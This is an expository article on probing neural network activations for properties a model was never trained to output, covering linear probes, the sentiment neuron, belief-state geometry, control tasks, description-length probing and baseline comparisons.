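# Finding capabilities a model was never trained for by probing its representations

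## What a probe is and what "never trained for" means

In machine learning, probing is a method for finding what information a neural network holds about its input. A researcher takes a trained network, records the numbers it computes internally as it processes a set of examples, and trains a second, much smaller predictor, called the probe, to recover a chosen property from those numbers. The method has drawn most attention when the network was never trained to output that property. Probes of image models trained without depth labels have recovered how far away objects are, and probes of a model trained only on lists of Othello moves have recovered the state of the board.

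Such results are easy to overstate, mostly because "the network has it" and "nobody trained it for that" can each mean several things, so the terms need defining first.

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms many weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear function to the results and passes the new list to the next layer. This new list is the layer's activation for the input, or for one part of the input such as a single word, and each entry in it belongs to one unit, or neuron. The network's representation of the input is the way these activations encode information about it. The weights in the sums start out random. Training adjusts them in many small steps to improve a single quantity, the training objective, such as the network's accuracy in predicting the next word of a text. Learning to predict the next word is called self-supervised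 because the text supplies the right answers and no human has to label anything. The objective scores only the output and doesn't specify what the layers in between compute, so researchers have to examine those layers to find out.

### The probing procedure

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the linear probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network to measure it without affecting it.

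Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an image network separates indoor from outdoor scenes. The researcher freezes the network so its weights can't change, runs several thousand photographs through it, and stores the activations of one chosen layer for each. A person or some other reliable source labels every photograph as indoor or outdoor, and the network never receives these labels. The researcher then fits the small predictor on some of the activation–label pairs and tests it on the rest. If it predicts well on the held-out pairs, the property is decodable from the layer. Testing on held-out pairs matters because a layer may have thousands or even millions of units, enough for a predictor to memorise its examples. Alain and Bengio warn that the readings of an overfitted probe are meaningless, and they suggest reducing the number of features first, for example by keeping a fixed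 random subset.

Their probe has the form

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

where $h$ is the activation, $W$ holds one row of weights for each possible answer, $b$ adds a constant to each answer's score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. With only two possible answers this comes down to one weighted sum and a threshold. For a numerical property, such as distance in metres, the researcher drops the softmax and uses the weighted sum itself. Fitting the classifier is a convex problem, meaning that the fitting procedure cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best.

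Why use such a weak predictor? The reason lies in a theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality. If $Y$ depends on $X$, and $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then $Z$ cannot contain more information about $X$ than $Y$ does:

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

No layer of the image network contains more information about the scene than the photograph did. A powerful enough predictor could skip the network and work from the pixels. The layers can rearrange the information until a weighted sum is enough to extract it, and a linear probe measures how far this rearrangement has gone. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a picture of a lion with a printout of raw hexadecimal code. The printout contains more information, but only the picture would help a person facing the lion.

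They also measured the rearrangement in ResNet-50, an image classifier, by probing for the object categories it had learned to output. A probe on the raw input got 99% of validation images wrong. The error fell at almost every block, reaching 31% at the last one. The network was trained on these categories, so the result concerns how it arrives at its answer. But they point out that the labels can be anything, so a probe can test for information about any chosen factor at a given place in the model.

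In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) lists as a built-in limit that researchers must choose a property before they can probe for it. The property usually comes from an existing labelled dataset, so he concludes that probing works mainly where researchers already have a guess about what might be there. Probes can therefore only test a model for capabilities that researchers have already thought of.

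### What the scores measure

Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe classifies correctly. It depends partly on how common each label is among those examples. If nine in ten photographs show outdoor scenes, a probe that ignores its input and always predicts "outdoor" scores 90%.

For numerical properties the usual score is R-squared,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

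which compares the probe's squared errors with those of someone who always guesses the average $\bar{y}$. A perfect probe scores 1, the constant guess scores 0, and a bad probe can go below zero on new data.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, suits yes-or-no properties. It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. It needs no threshold and does not depend on the proportion of positives. *BARTSmiles* (2022) uses it in a typical way, to evaluate units of a network that learned from unlabeled molecules. On one task from ClinTox, a dataset about drugs and toxicity, a single unit reached 0.77, and seven units together reached 0.987.

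None of these numbers means much alone. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The score depends on the probe, the network, the dataset used to train the network, and the dataset used to train the probe. Without a comparison, nobody can tell which of the four is responsible for it.

### The sentiment neuron

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017), a paper from OpenAI, made many people take the idea seriously. It describes a recurrent network trained on 82 million Amazon product reviews. A recurrent network reads text in order and updates a running state, in this case 4,096 numbers, at every step. This one was trained to predict the next byte, which for English text means the next character. It never received a label marking a review as favourable or unfavourable.

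The team then ran labelled reviews through the frozen network, took the state after the last character, and fitted a linear probe with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful units to zero. The probe needed surprisingly few units. For one of them, the distribution of values over the IMDB film reviews had two clear peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a probe on all 4,096 units.

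On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which consists of single sentences from film reviews, the full representation reached 91.8%, against 90.2% for the best earlier system, an ensemble of 30 models. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the announcement that accompanied the paper, reports that the probe needed 11 labelled sentences to match one earlier system trained on 6,920. This is perhaps more telling than the score, because 11 sentences are too few to teach a predictor what sentiment is and can at most show it which part of the representation to use.

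Radford and colleagues then tried an intervention, which means changing the activations while the network runs. They held the sentiment unit at a fixed value while the network wrote reviews. At 1 it wrote praise, such as a rave about a hammock, and at −1 it wrote complaints about broken goods and wasted money. The unit clearly affects what the network writes, but the control was imperfect. Some of the negative samples contain cheerful sentences, possibly because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The paper also prints random samples where a success rate would have been more convincing.

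How special is the unit? Radford and colleagues took the small gap between 92.30% and 92.88% to suggest that nearly everything the network retains about sentiment sits in that one number. That inference does not hold up. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, used the released weights and fitted probes with the unit left out. Accuracy on IMDB barely moved, from 92.28% with all units to 91.77% without it, and on the Treebank it rose by a tenth of a point. Most random sets of 100 units beat the sentiment unit there. So the unit is sufficient for a good classifier and quite unnecessary for one, because the other units carry the same information between them. (They removed the unit from the probe's input and left the network alone, so their result does not touch the finding that the unit steers the text.)

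They also found a weakness in reading only the final state. Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every Treebank test sentence cut the probe's accuracy from 91.76% to 52.17%, close to chance. At least on short texts, the last few characters can outweigh everything before them.

Later work found something similar in transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, though in a different form. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a sentiment *direction*, a weighted combination of many activation values, in the small model GPT-2. Individual neurons contribute to this direction, and some handle negation. For example, one responds to negative words that follow a contraction with "not".

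### Three meanings of "never trained for"

The 2017 network was never trained to detect sentiment, in the sense that its training objective rewarded only correct byte predictions. This is the weakest sense of "never trained for" and by far the most common one in the probing literature.

The network did have examples to learn from, because product reviews are almost entirely about whether people liked the product. Radford and colleagues chose reviews because they wanted a corpus that resembled the sentiment task. A network predicts the next character of a review better if it keeps track of the reviewer's mood. The choice of data also limited what the network could do. It was worse than an earlier network trained on books at judging how closely two image captions are related in meaning, which Radford and colleagues attributed to the lack of anything like captions among product reviews.

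A stronger claim is that the training data contained no examples of the property. This can be true to different degrees. The Othello model was never shown a board, but the lists of moves it was trained on determine the board completely. Photographs have no distance labels but contain many cues to distance. The claim is hard to make for a language model that has read a large part of the web, because somebody has probably written about whatever property is being probed.

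In the last sense, developers have tried to remove a capability, either by filtering the training data or by further training meant to erase it. They have claimed that the capability is gone, so finding it with a probe is evidence about whether they succeeded. Finding sentiment in a review model contradicts no such claim. The three cases warrant different amounts of surprise, and headlines about an "untrained" ability seldom make clear which case applies.

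### Learned, emergent and causal

A successful probe can be trivial. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes conditions to rule out such cases. It starts from the world state, which is the situation behind the data. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the world state is the living room, and the network receives only camera images of it. The network contains a world model if a simple function of its activations yields a simplified version of that state, such as the robot's position on a floor plan. "Simple" often means linear, so this first step is an ordinary probe. With the sentiment neuron, the world includes the reviewer and their feelings, the data are the text, and the world model is a single number.

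The world model is *learned* if no comparably simple function of the input already gives it. Word vectors, for example, place countries and capitals in regular relations to each other, but counts of which words occur together already have roughly that structure. A probe that finds it deeper in a network may therefore be finding something that was already in the data.

Whether the sentiment neuron passes depends on what counts as simple. Li and colleagues class the neuron as a reading of one coordinate. The equivalent for the raw text is reading one character, which can't reveal a review's sentiment, so the neuron passes easily by that standard. If the rival function can be a weighted sum over words and short phrases, the neuron has almost no advantage on long reviews. Radford and colleagues list a classifier of that type at 91.87% on IMDB, less than half a point below the neuron. On short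 sentences from film reviews, where single words help less, the network's full representation scores 86.9% and a similar classifier scores 79.4%. The case that the network learned more than word-counting therefore rests on the short texts.

The world model is *emergent* if no simple function of the output gives it either. A network trained to label sentiment will contain sentiment just before its last step, so sentiment is not emergent there. The neuron qualifies because no simple function of a next-character prediction gives sentiment. This use of the word is narrower than the common one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) applies "emergent" to capabilities that arise unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict, whereas the criterion here does not depend on surprise or timing.

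Finally, the world model is *causal* if changing it changes the output in the way the world model predicts. The experiment with the fixed unit is the standard example. Li and colleagues add that the effect is only partial, since the reviewer's mood does not fully determine the next letter. They call a world model "causally complete" only if it fully determines the output. They expect to find such world models in small networks with artificial tasks, and think they are unlikely in a chatbot.

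### Decodable, used, capable

The causal criterion exists because a network can contain information that it never uses. Suppose half of a layer's activation encodes a perfect world model, but all the later layers read only the other half. A probe on that layer would succeed every time, even though the information it found has no effect on the output. Belinkov attributes the problem to the probing procedure, in which the researcher trains the network on one task and the probe on another, so the probe's score gives no information about the first task. Decodable information counts as used only if the network relies on it to produce its output. Establishing this requires an intervention or something equivalent, because even a high score on held-out examples is not enough.

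A capability, by contrast, belongs to the whole model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines capabilities as the tasks or functions that a system can perform, and how competently, in specific conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts Harding and Sharadin's philosophical account, in which a system has a capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". By either definition, the 92.30% is not a capability of the review network. The network only produced characters. The researchers used labelled reviews to fit the threshold that turned the value of one of its units into a verdict on a film review. They would have had to test separately whether anyone could get the network to deliver such verdicts in its own output.

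A capability also doesn't guarantee a world model. Li and colleagues give the example of a program that has no model of tic-tac-toe but predicts every position without error by looking up the sequence of moves in a table.

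## Theory: why training on one task can produce knowledge of another

The prediction task alone determines what information a perfect predictor needs, but good prediction does not require any particular mechanism. For example, a lookup table for tic-tac-toe predicts every position without a model of the game.

A network that reads a sequence and outputs a probability for each possible next symbol is usually trained with cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the symbol that came next. For any given history, this loss is lowest when the output matches the true probabilities. If two histories call for different probabilities but the network's internal state is the same after both, its output is also the same, and is therefore wrong after at least one of them. An optimal predictor must therefore have different internal states after the two histories.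 When the probabilities differ because of some hidden fact about the process, these states carry information about that fact.

### Two coins

Coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 20%. Someone picks one at random and tosses it repeatedly, and a network learns to predict the next toss. The sequence heads, heads, tails has probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 with coin A and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 with coin B. The odds on A are 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8, and the best forecast of heads is

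$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

After heads, tails, tails, the odds reverse and the forecast drops to 0.32. A network with the same internal state after both sequences could do no better than forecast 0.5 for each, which would raise its average loss by about 0.1 bits per prediction.

So the network must encode the probability that the coin is A, or something equivalent, even though it never sees a label for the coin. Each head multiplies the odds of A by four and each tail divides them by four, so the network could instead keep a running count of heads minus tails. The argument establishes which histories the network must distinguish, but not the format in which it encodes them.

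There is a catch. If $b$ is the probability of coin A, the forecast of heads is $q = 0.2 + 0.6b$, and therefore

$$b = \frac{q - 0.2}{0.6}$$

Anyone can calculate the 0.8 from the forecast of 0.68 without looking inside the network. Because a simple function of the output gives this world model, it is not emergent by the criterion of Li and colleagues. It hardly counts as learned either, since the logarithm of the odds is a weighted sum of the raw tosses. Finding the coin with a probe would therefore not reveal any knowledge beyond the task.

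The catch doesn't apply to a process in which two histories give the same next-step forecast but different later ones. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple example, which repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that the random bit comes next, so the forecast is 50–50. After "10", the forecast is also 50–50, because the 0 could be either the random bit or the fixed 0. If the next symbol is a 0 in both cases, the one after it must be 0 following "010" and 1 following "100". A predictor that had kept only its 50–50 forecast could not tell these cases apart.

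### Belief-state geometry

This process is a hidden Markov model, a machine that moves among hidden states and emits a symbol at each move. An observer's belief state is a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state. When symbol $x$ arrives, the belief state $\eta$ changes to

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where the matrix $T^{(x)}$ holds the probability of each move that emits $x$, and the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one. For the coins, the belief starts at (0.5, 0.5), goes to (0.8, 0.2) after one head and (0.94, 0.06) after two, and returns to (0.8, 0.2) after the tail. With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle.

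Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from such machines, calculated the correct belief state for each input, and fitted linear probes to recover it. For a process called Mess3, with three hidden states and three symbols, the correct belief states form a fractal in the triangle. A linear probe on the 64 numbers of the final layer recovered this fractal, which emerged gradually over training. The probe still recovered it when fitted on 20% of the inputs and tested on the rest. When the team shuffled which belief state went with which input, the probe's outputs collapsed to a point.

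The fractal has the same weakness as evidence as the coins. Distances between Mess3's belief states closely follow distances between its next-symbol forecasts, so a network that represented only the forecasts could produce most of the fractal. A process that emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 exactly when the first two differ, provides better evidence. It has 36 belief states, many of which share a forecast. Distances between the belief states recovered by the probe matched the true distances with an R-squared of 0.95, but matched distances between next-symbol forecasts with an R-squared of only 0.31. Part of that gap is expected because the regression was fitted to the belief states, but it could not have recovered them from activations that held only the forecasts.

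For this second process, the geometry was not in any single layer, including the final one. It appeared only when the team concatenated the activations of all layers. Its absence from the final layer fits the theory, since that layer only has to produce the forecast. But a researcher who probed one layer at a time would have missed the geometry.

These machines had three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. There is less evidence from larger models. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that when the prompt contains output from a hidden Markov model, large language models encode the belief states linearly, and that changing these encoded states changes the predictions. The earlier objection also applies here, because the next-symbol forecast is a linear function of the belief state and could be responsible for the effect. On natural text,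 *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for similar shapes in which only one candidate had both predictive and causal support.

Architecture may also matter. Shai and colleagues expected other kinds of network to have this geometry. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports a similar geometry in Mamba, which uses a running state instead of attention. It also reports that an LSTM, an older recurrent design, failed to carry its beliefs forward as its hidden state changed.

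### Why store information before it is needed

A recurrent network carries information about past symbols forward only in its running state, so if that state doesn't distinguish "01" from "10", the network can't recover the difference later. Shai and colleagues cite a theorem by Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), which implies that such a network can predict the next symbol as well as possible only if its state retains all the information from the past that is relevant to the entire future.

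A transformer can instead go back to the original symbols, because attention lets each position use the activations at earlier ones. But it has a limited number of layers in which to work from them, and a later position needs fewer layers if an earlier one has already done some of the work. Training also encourages this early work, because the loss sums the errors at all positions, including later ones that the early computation affects through attention.

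*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) calls this pre-caching and uses a task built to isolate it. At each position, a small transformer receives a random number $x$. It usually has to output that number, but occasionally it has to output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the ten previous numbers. The sine of the current number is therefore useful only at later positions. Linear probes still found it at the current position, even when the sums came up only 1% of the time and about nine in ten of the sines were never needed. The number and its sine are almost uncorrelated, so a linear probe could not have computed the sine from the number.

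They then blocked the training signal that runs from later errors to earlier activations. Networks trained this way had losses of 0.97 to 1.26, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero and less than 0.1 for normally trained networks.

For ordinary language the effect was much smaller. A model of GPT-2's size reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with the signal blocked, compared with 5.33 when it could not use earlier positions at all. Later predictions therefore rely mostly on information that earlier positions computed for their own predictions, which Wu and colleagues call breadcrumbs. The gap between normal and blocked training grew with model size, up to the largest model they tried, which had 2.8 billion parameters. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) found a wider gap, 3.29 against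 2.53, in tiny models trained on children's stories. Probes for grammatical categories did about equally well in both versions, so simple syntax apparently does not need pre-caching.

### Why a linear probe can find it

The argument so far does not imply that a network will encode the information linearly. A nonlinear encoding would work just as well if later layers could decode it. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the two-random-bits process perfectly, even though its belief states are not linearly decodable. The linear encodings in trained networks therefore need a separate explanation.

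Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, look for an explanation in the transformer's architecture. Attention moves information between positions through linear maps, and the last step computes each word's score as a weighted sum of activations. If a weighted sum has to register "France" in both "I went to Paris" and "I visited Marseille", the relevant information must lie in the same directions in both contexts, because the weights are fixed.

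The theorem's definition of a feature already requires that a linear map can read the feature out, so the theorem is weaker than it sounds. It does not establish which properties a transformer reads in this way. The final weighted sum is also of little help with emergent properties, which by definition no simple function of the output reveals, so the argument for those properties has to rest on attention.

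Their experiment is more informative. They replaced the linear last step with a small non-linear network and trained the whole model on division in arithmetic modulo 97. The model reached about 95% accuracy on validation examples, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. In some runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded only in those runs. Jiang and colleagues had argued in 2024 that linear structure comes from the training process, whatever the architecture. The runs where the probe failed count against that as a complete explanation, though training could still favour linear layouts where the architecture allows several. They also show that a failed linear probe is weak evidence that information is absent, since the small non-linear network could recover the answer from the same activations.

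### Imperfect predictors and agents

Real networks don't predict optimally, and knowing some hidden facts would barely improve their predictions. If the coins landed heads 51% and 49% of the time, knowing for certain which coin was being tossed would reduce the average prediction loss by only about 0.0003 bits per toss. Training could easily miss a gain that small. Optimal prediction of the training sequences also doesn't determine what a network does on new ones. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) makes this point about a setting much like the two coins.

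Theorems about agents assume a limit on failure instead of perfect performance. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that chooses actions to reach a given goal. It defines a world model as an estimate, for every state and action, of the probability $p$ that the action leads to a given next state. This definition is more demanding than that of Li and colleagues, which covers only the current state.

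They assume an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions, fixed probabilities and a route from every state to every other. The agent observes the state fully and does not randomise. For every goal with up to $n$ successive sub-goals, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Its choices then determine an estimate $\hat{p}$ of each such probability, with

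$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an even chance, with $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.075.

The proof extracts the estimate by giving the agent either-or goals. For example, an agent might have to push a door ten times when each push has a 70% chance of opening it. The agent's first action commits it to making the door open either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. An optimal agent commits to "more than $k$" for every $k$ up to 6 and to "at most $k$" from 7 onwards, which implies that the probability is near 0.7.

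Richens and colleagues also prove that nobody can recover these probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes. The guarantee therefore does not cover a network that only predicts the next word. In simulations with 20 states and five actions, their method recovered accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average.

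The theorem shows that an agent with proven competence has knowledge, whereas a researcher using a probe starts with information inside the agent and wants to learn about its competence. The theorem is also based on the agent's choices, so it doesn't show where the world model is in the activations or whether the agent plans with it.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomise and see only part of the state, provided $\delta$ is below one half. But the goals still refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without being able to detect that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals refer only to observations, an optimal agent need not model the underlying world.

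*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) comes closest to the original argument about histories. Nayebi assumes only that an agent performs well on average, and asks which histories its memory must distinguish. Suppose an agent bets on the next coin toss after either heads-heads-tails or heads-tails-tails. The right bets are opposite, and each wins 68% of the time. An agent whose memory is identical in the two cases wins 50% on average, about 26% less than the best possible. An agent that falls short of the best by less than that must have a memory that distinguishes the two histories.

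### By-products

Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test. Networks may still make such distinctions, but the theory does not predict whether they will.

Rofin and colleagues identify one way that training on one task can produce knowledge of another. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a computation that helps at one position also runs where it is useless. In one of their tasks, the first half of each sequence is random and the second half repeats the most frequent symbol so far. Tracking that symbol cannot improve predictions in the first half, but probes detect a record of it there. Probes detect it much less reliably when the researchers give the two halves separate weights and also block the training signal from later errors. Shared weights and the signal from later errors also help explain why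 a network trained on Othello moves encodes squares that have no bearing on the next legal move.

Even these features are useful somewhere in the sequence. Training creates no such pressure to represent a property that helps at no position. If a probe still finds that property, the information most likely came from the input, which a network can pass along almost unchanged, or from the probe's own training.

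## Control experiments: what the input and the probe contribute

By the data-processing inequality, a network's activations cannot contain more information about a property than its input does. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, pushed this to an awkward conclusion. They considered BERT, a language model whose training consists largely of filling in missing words. If no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, anyone could in principle work back from the activations to the sentence, so

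$$I(T; S) = I(T; \mathrm{BERT}(S))$$

where $S$ is the sentence and $T$ is a property such as a word's part of speech. The activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The same is true of a network with random weights, as long as it keeps different sentences apart. A probe therefore can't show that a network has added information to its input, only that the information has become easier to read.

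A place name such as "Ouagadougou" determines a latitude without stating it, and anyone with an atlas can look it up. Training stored something like an atlas in the language model's weights, so probes can predict latitudes from its activations for such names. But a probe with enough labelled examples could learn the latitudes from the names alone. It is therefore useful to compare what a predictor learns from the activations with what it would learn from the raw input, given the same examples.

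A probe may score well for reasons that have little to do with the network's training. The probe may have learned the task from the labels it was trained on. The input may contain the answer, as when a place name includes the name of a state. Or the architecture alone may produce features the probe can use, in which case a probe on a network with random weights would score about as well.

### Networks with random weights

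The simplest check is to run the same probe on an untrained network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) did this for ELMo, a two-layer recurrent language model trained to predict the next word and, reading backwards, the previous one. A linear probe assigned words to 45 parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second, and 96.3% on an untrained recurrent network.

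The probe scored less than one percentage point higher on ELMo than on the untrained network, but this gap understates the effect of ELMo's training. The untrained network received ELMo's trained word vectors as its input, and only the layers that combine words were random. Most words also have one usual part of speech, so a probe can do well just by recognising the word. On a harder task, finding the word on which each word depends grammatically, the probe scored 79.9% on the untrained network and 89.7% on ELMo's first layer.

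### Control tasks

To measure how much a probe can learn by itself, Hewitt and Liang invented the control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared, so that "run" might always count as an adjective. No language model has learned these labels. A probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Subtracting this score from the real one gives the probe's selectivity:

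$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

The linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the control task's random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A non-linear probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. A probe that can memorise so much would do well on almost any labels, so its 97.3% is poor evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised the selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by 0.1 points.

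Selectivity also distinguishes ELMo from the untrained network. For linear probes, it was 31.4 on ELMo's second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network, although accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on the untrained network rely on recognising individual words, which is harder from ELMo's second layer.

When researchers shuffle labels for a control, the shuffling must preserve the shortcut they suspect the probe of using. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position.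 The real probes beat the controls by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another, so they were detecting more than position.

One objection to control experiments is that control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe, since some layers make words easier to recognise than others. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a prompting-based probe got 74.48% of its random labels right. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite.

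Pimentel and colleagues object to selectivity in principle. The best solution to a control task is a lookup table, so selectivity penalises probes for memorising, and they argue that memorising words is part of knowing a language. They would always use the strongest probe available, because a weaker one gives a looser lower bound on the information present. Using strong probes, they compared a multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. For parts of speech, BERT did better in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations, its largest advantage, in English, was 12% of the total uncertainty about the labels.

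The two camps are partly answering different questions. The strongest probe gives the best estimate of how much information is present, but the data-processing inequality already settles that question for anything the input determines. Testing whether training has made the information easy to read requires accounting for how much the probe contributes.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure that effort in bits. Suppose a sender has both the activations and the labels, a receiver has only the activations, and the sender wants to transmit the labels in as short a message as possible. The sender transmits a small first block of labels at full cost. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue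 until the receiver has all the labels. The total length is

$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{m} \; \sum_{(x,y) \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_j(y \mid x)}$$

where $K$ is the number of possible labels, $n_1$ is the size of the first block, $B_j$ is the $j$-th of $m$ blocks of activations $x$ and labels $y$, and $q_j(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a probe trained on all the earlier blocks gives to the correct label. A label to which the probe gave a probability of one half costs one bit, and a label at 99% costs about 0.014 bits. A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well makes the early blocks expensive. Another version of the method charges for the probe's weights directly.

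On ELMo's first layer, a non-linear probe scored 97.5% on real parts of speech and 91.9% on random ones. With the version of code length that includes the probe's weights, the real labels took 85 kilobits and the random ones 470. On the word vectors below that layer, accuracy was higher for the random labels, 96.3% against 93.7%, but they still needed a longer code, 267 kilobits against 163. Voita and Titov repeated this last comparison with ten different probe designs. The random labels had higher accuracy in eight of them but never had a shorter code.

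They also replaced ELMo's upper layers with random matrices. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, encoding the labels took 483 kilobits from the word vectors alone, 273 from the random network's first layer and 209 from the trained network's first layer. So about three quarters of the saving came from mixing in the surrounding words with random weights, and the rest came from training. The two versions of the method usually agree, but they disagreed on the task of deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing. The random network's second layer did slightly better than the trained one when the code length included the probe's weights, but the trained layer did clearly better under the block-by-block version.

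### Conditional probing

A layer can also lose a fair comparison for a bad reason. Suppose a deep layer has discarded some information about which word it is processing but has gained information about the context. A probe on that layer may then score no higher than a probe on the plain word vectors, even though the layer contains something new. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, describes the remedy that Hewitt, Ethayarajh, Liang and Manning introduced in 2021. They train one probe on the baseline $B$ and another on the baseline and the layer $H$ together. For a numerical property, the gain is

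$$R^2_{B,H} - R^2_B$$

and for categories the same subtraction uses the probes' prediction losses. Measured this way, deeper layers of language models added more to the word vectors than separate comparisons had suggested.

### Can any baseline settle the matter?

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, argue that neither baselines nor restricted probes can establish that a network has learned grammatical structure. They trained probes to identify a word's neighbours from its BERT activation. Using the best layers, the probes identified the next word 62.3% of the time and the previous word 51.2%, compared with 6 to 12% for neighbouring words using BERT's input layer. Each activation therefore partly encodes the surrounding words. A probe for grammar might learn grammar from those encoded words, as any parser learns it from text.

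Control tasks cannot rule this out, because neighbouring words don't help predict random labels. A network with random weights comes closer to ruling it out because it also mixes in neighbouring words, but a trained network could beat it just by preserving information about those words better. Conditional probing with word vectors as the baseline has the same limitation. Restricting the probe would work only if we could prove that the restricted probe is too weak to learn the task, and Kunz and Kuhlmann know of no such proof.

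I think this objection succeeds against the strong claim. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review, still treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", but a control task cannot show that much. High selectivity makes word-by-word memorisation an unlikely explanation but does not rule out the others. Kunz and Kuhlmann make the more modest suggestion that activations contain features that are more or less helpful for learning a task. That claim can at least be quantified, given a scale.

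### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg's proposal, from October 2026, is such a scale. The researcher first declares some restricted information $O$, such as the letters in a name or the word counts in a review. The floor is the best score that $O$ allows, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input $I$ allows. For a numerical property $T$,

$$\text{floor} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \text{ceiling} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

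Each is the share of the variation in $T$ that disappears once someone has that information. The gap between them is the headroom, and the probe's result becomes the share of it that the probe recovers:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Despite its name, the floor doesn't stop a probe from scoring lower, in which case the share is negative.

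The same calculation can be applied to the 2017 sentiment network, with accuracy in place of R-squared and 100% as the ceiling. On long film reviews, a probe on all the network's units scored 92.88% and a classifier based on words and short phrases scored 91.87%, so the probe recovered 1.01 of the 8.13 points between the classifier and the ceiling, or 12%. On single sentences, the scores were 86.9% and 79.4%, so the probe recovered 36% of the gap, which makes this result better evidence than the one on long reviews, despite the lower raw score.

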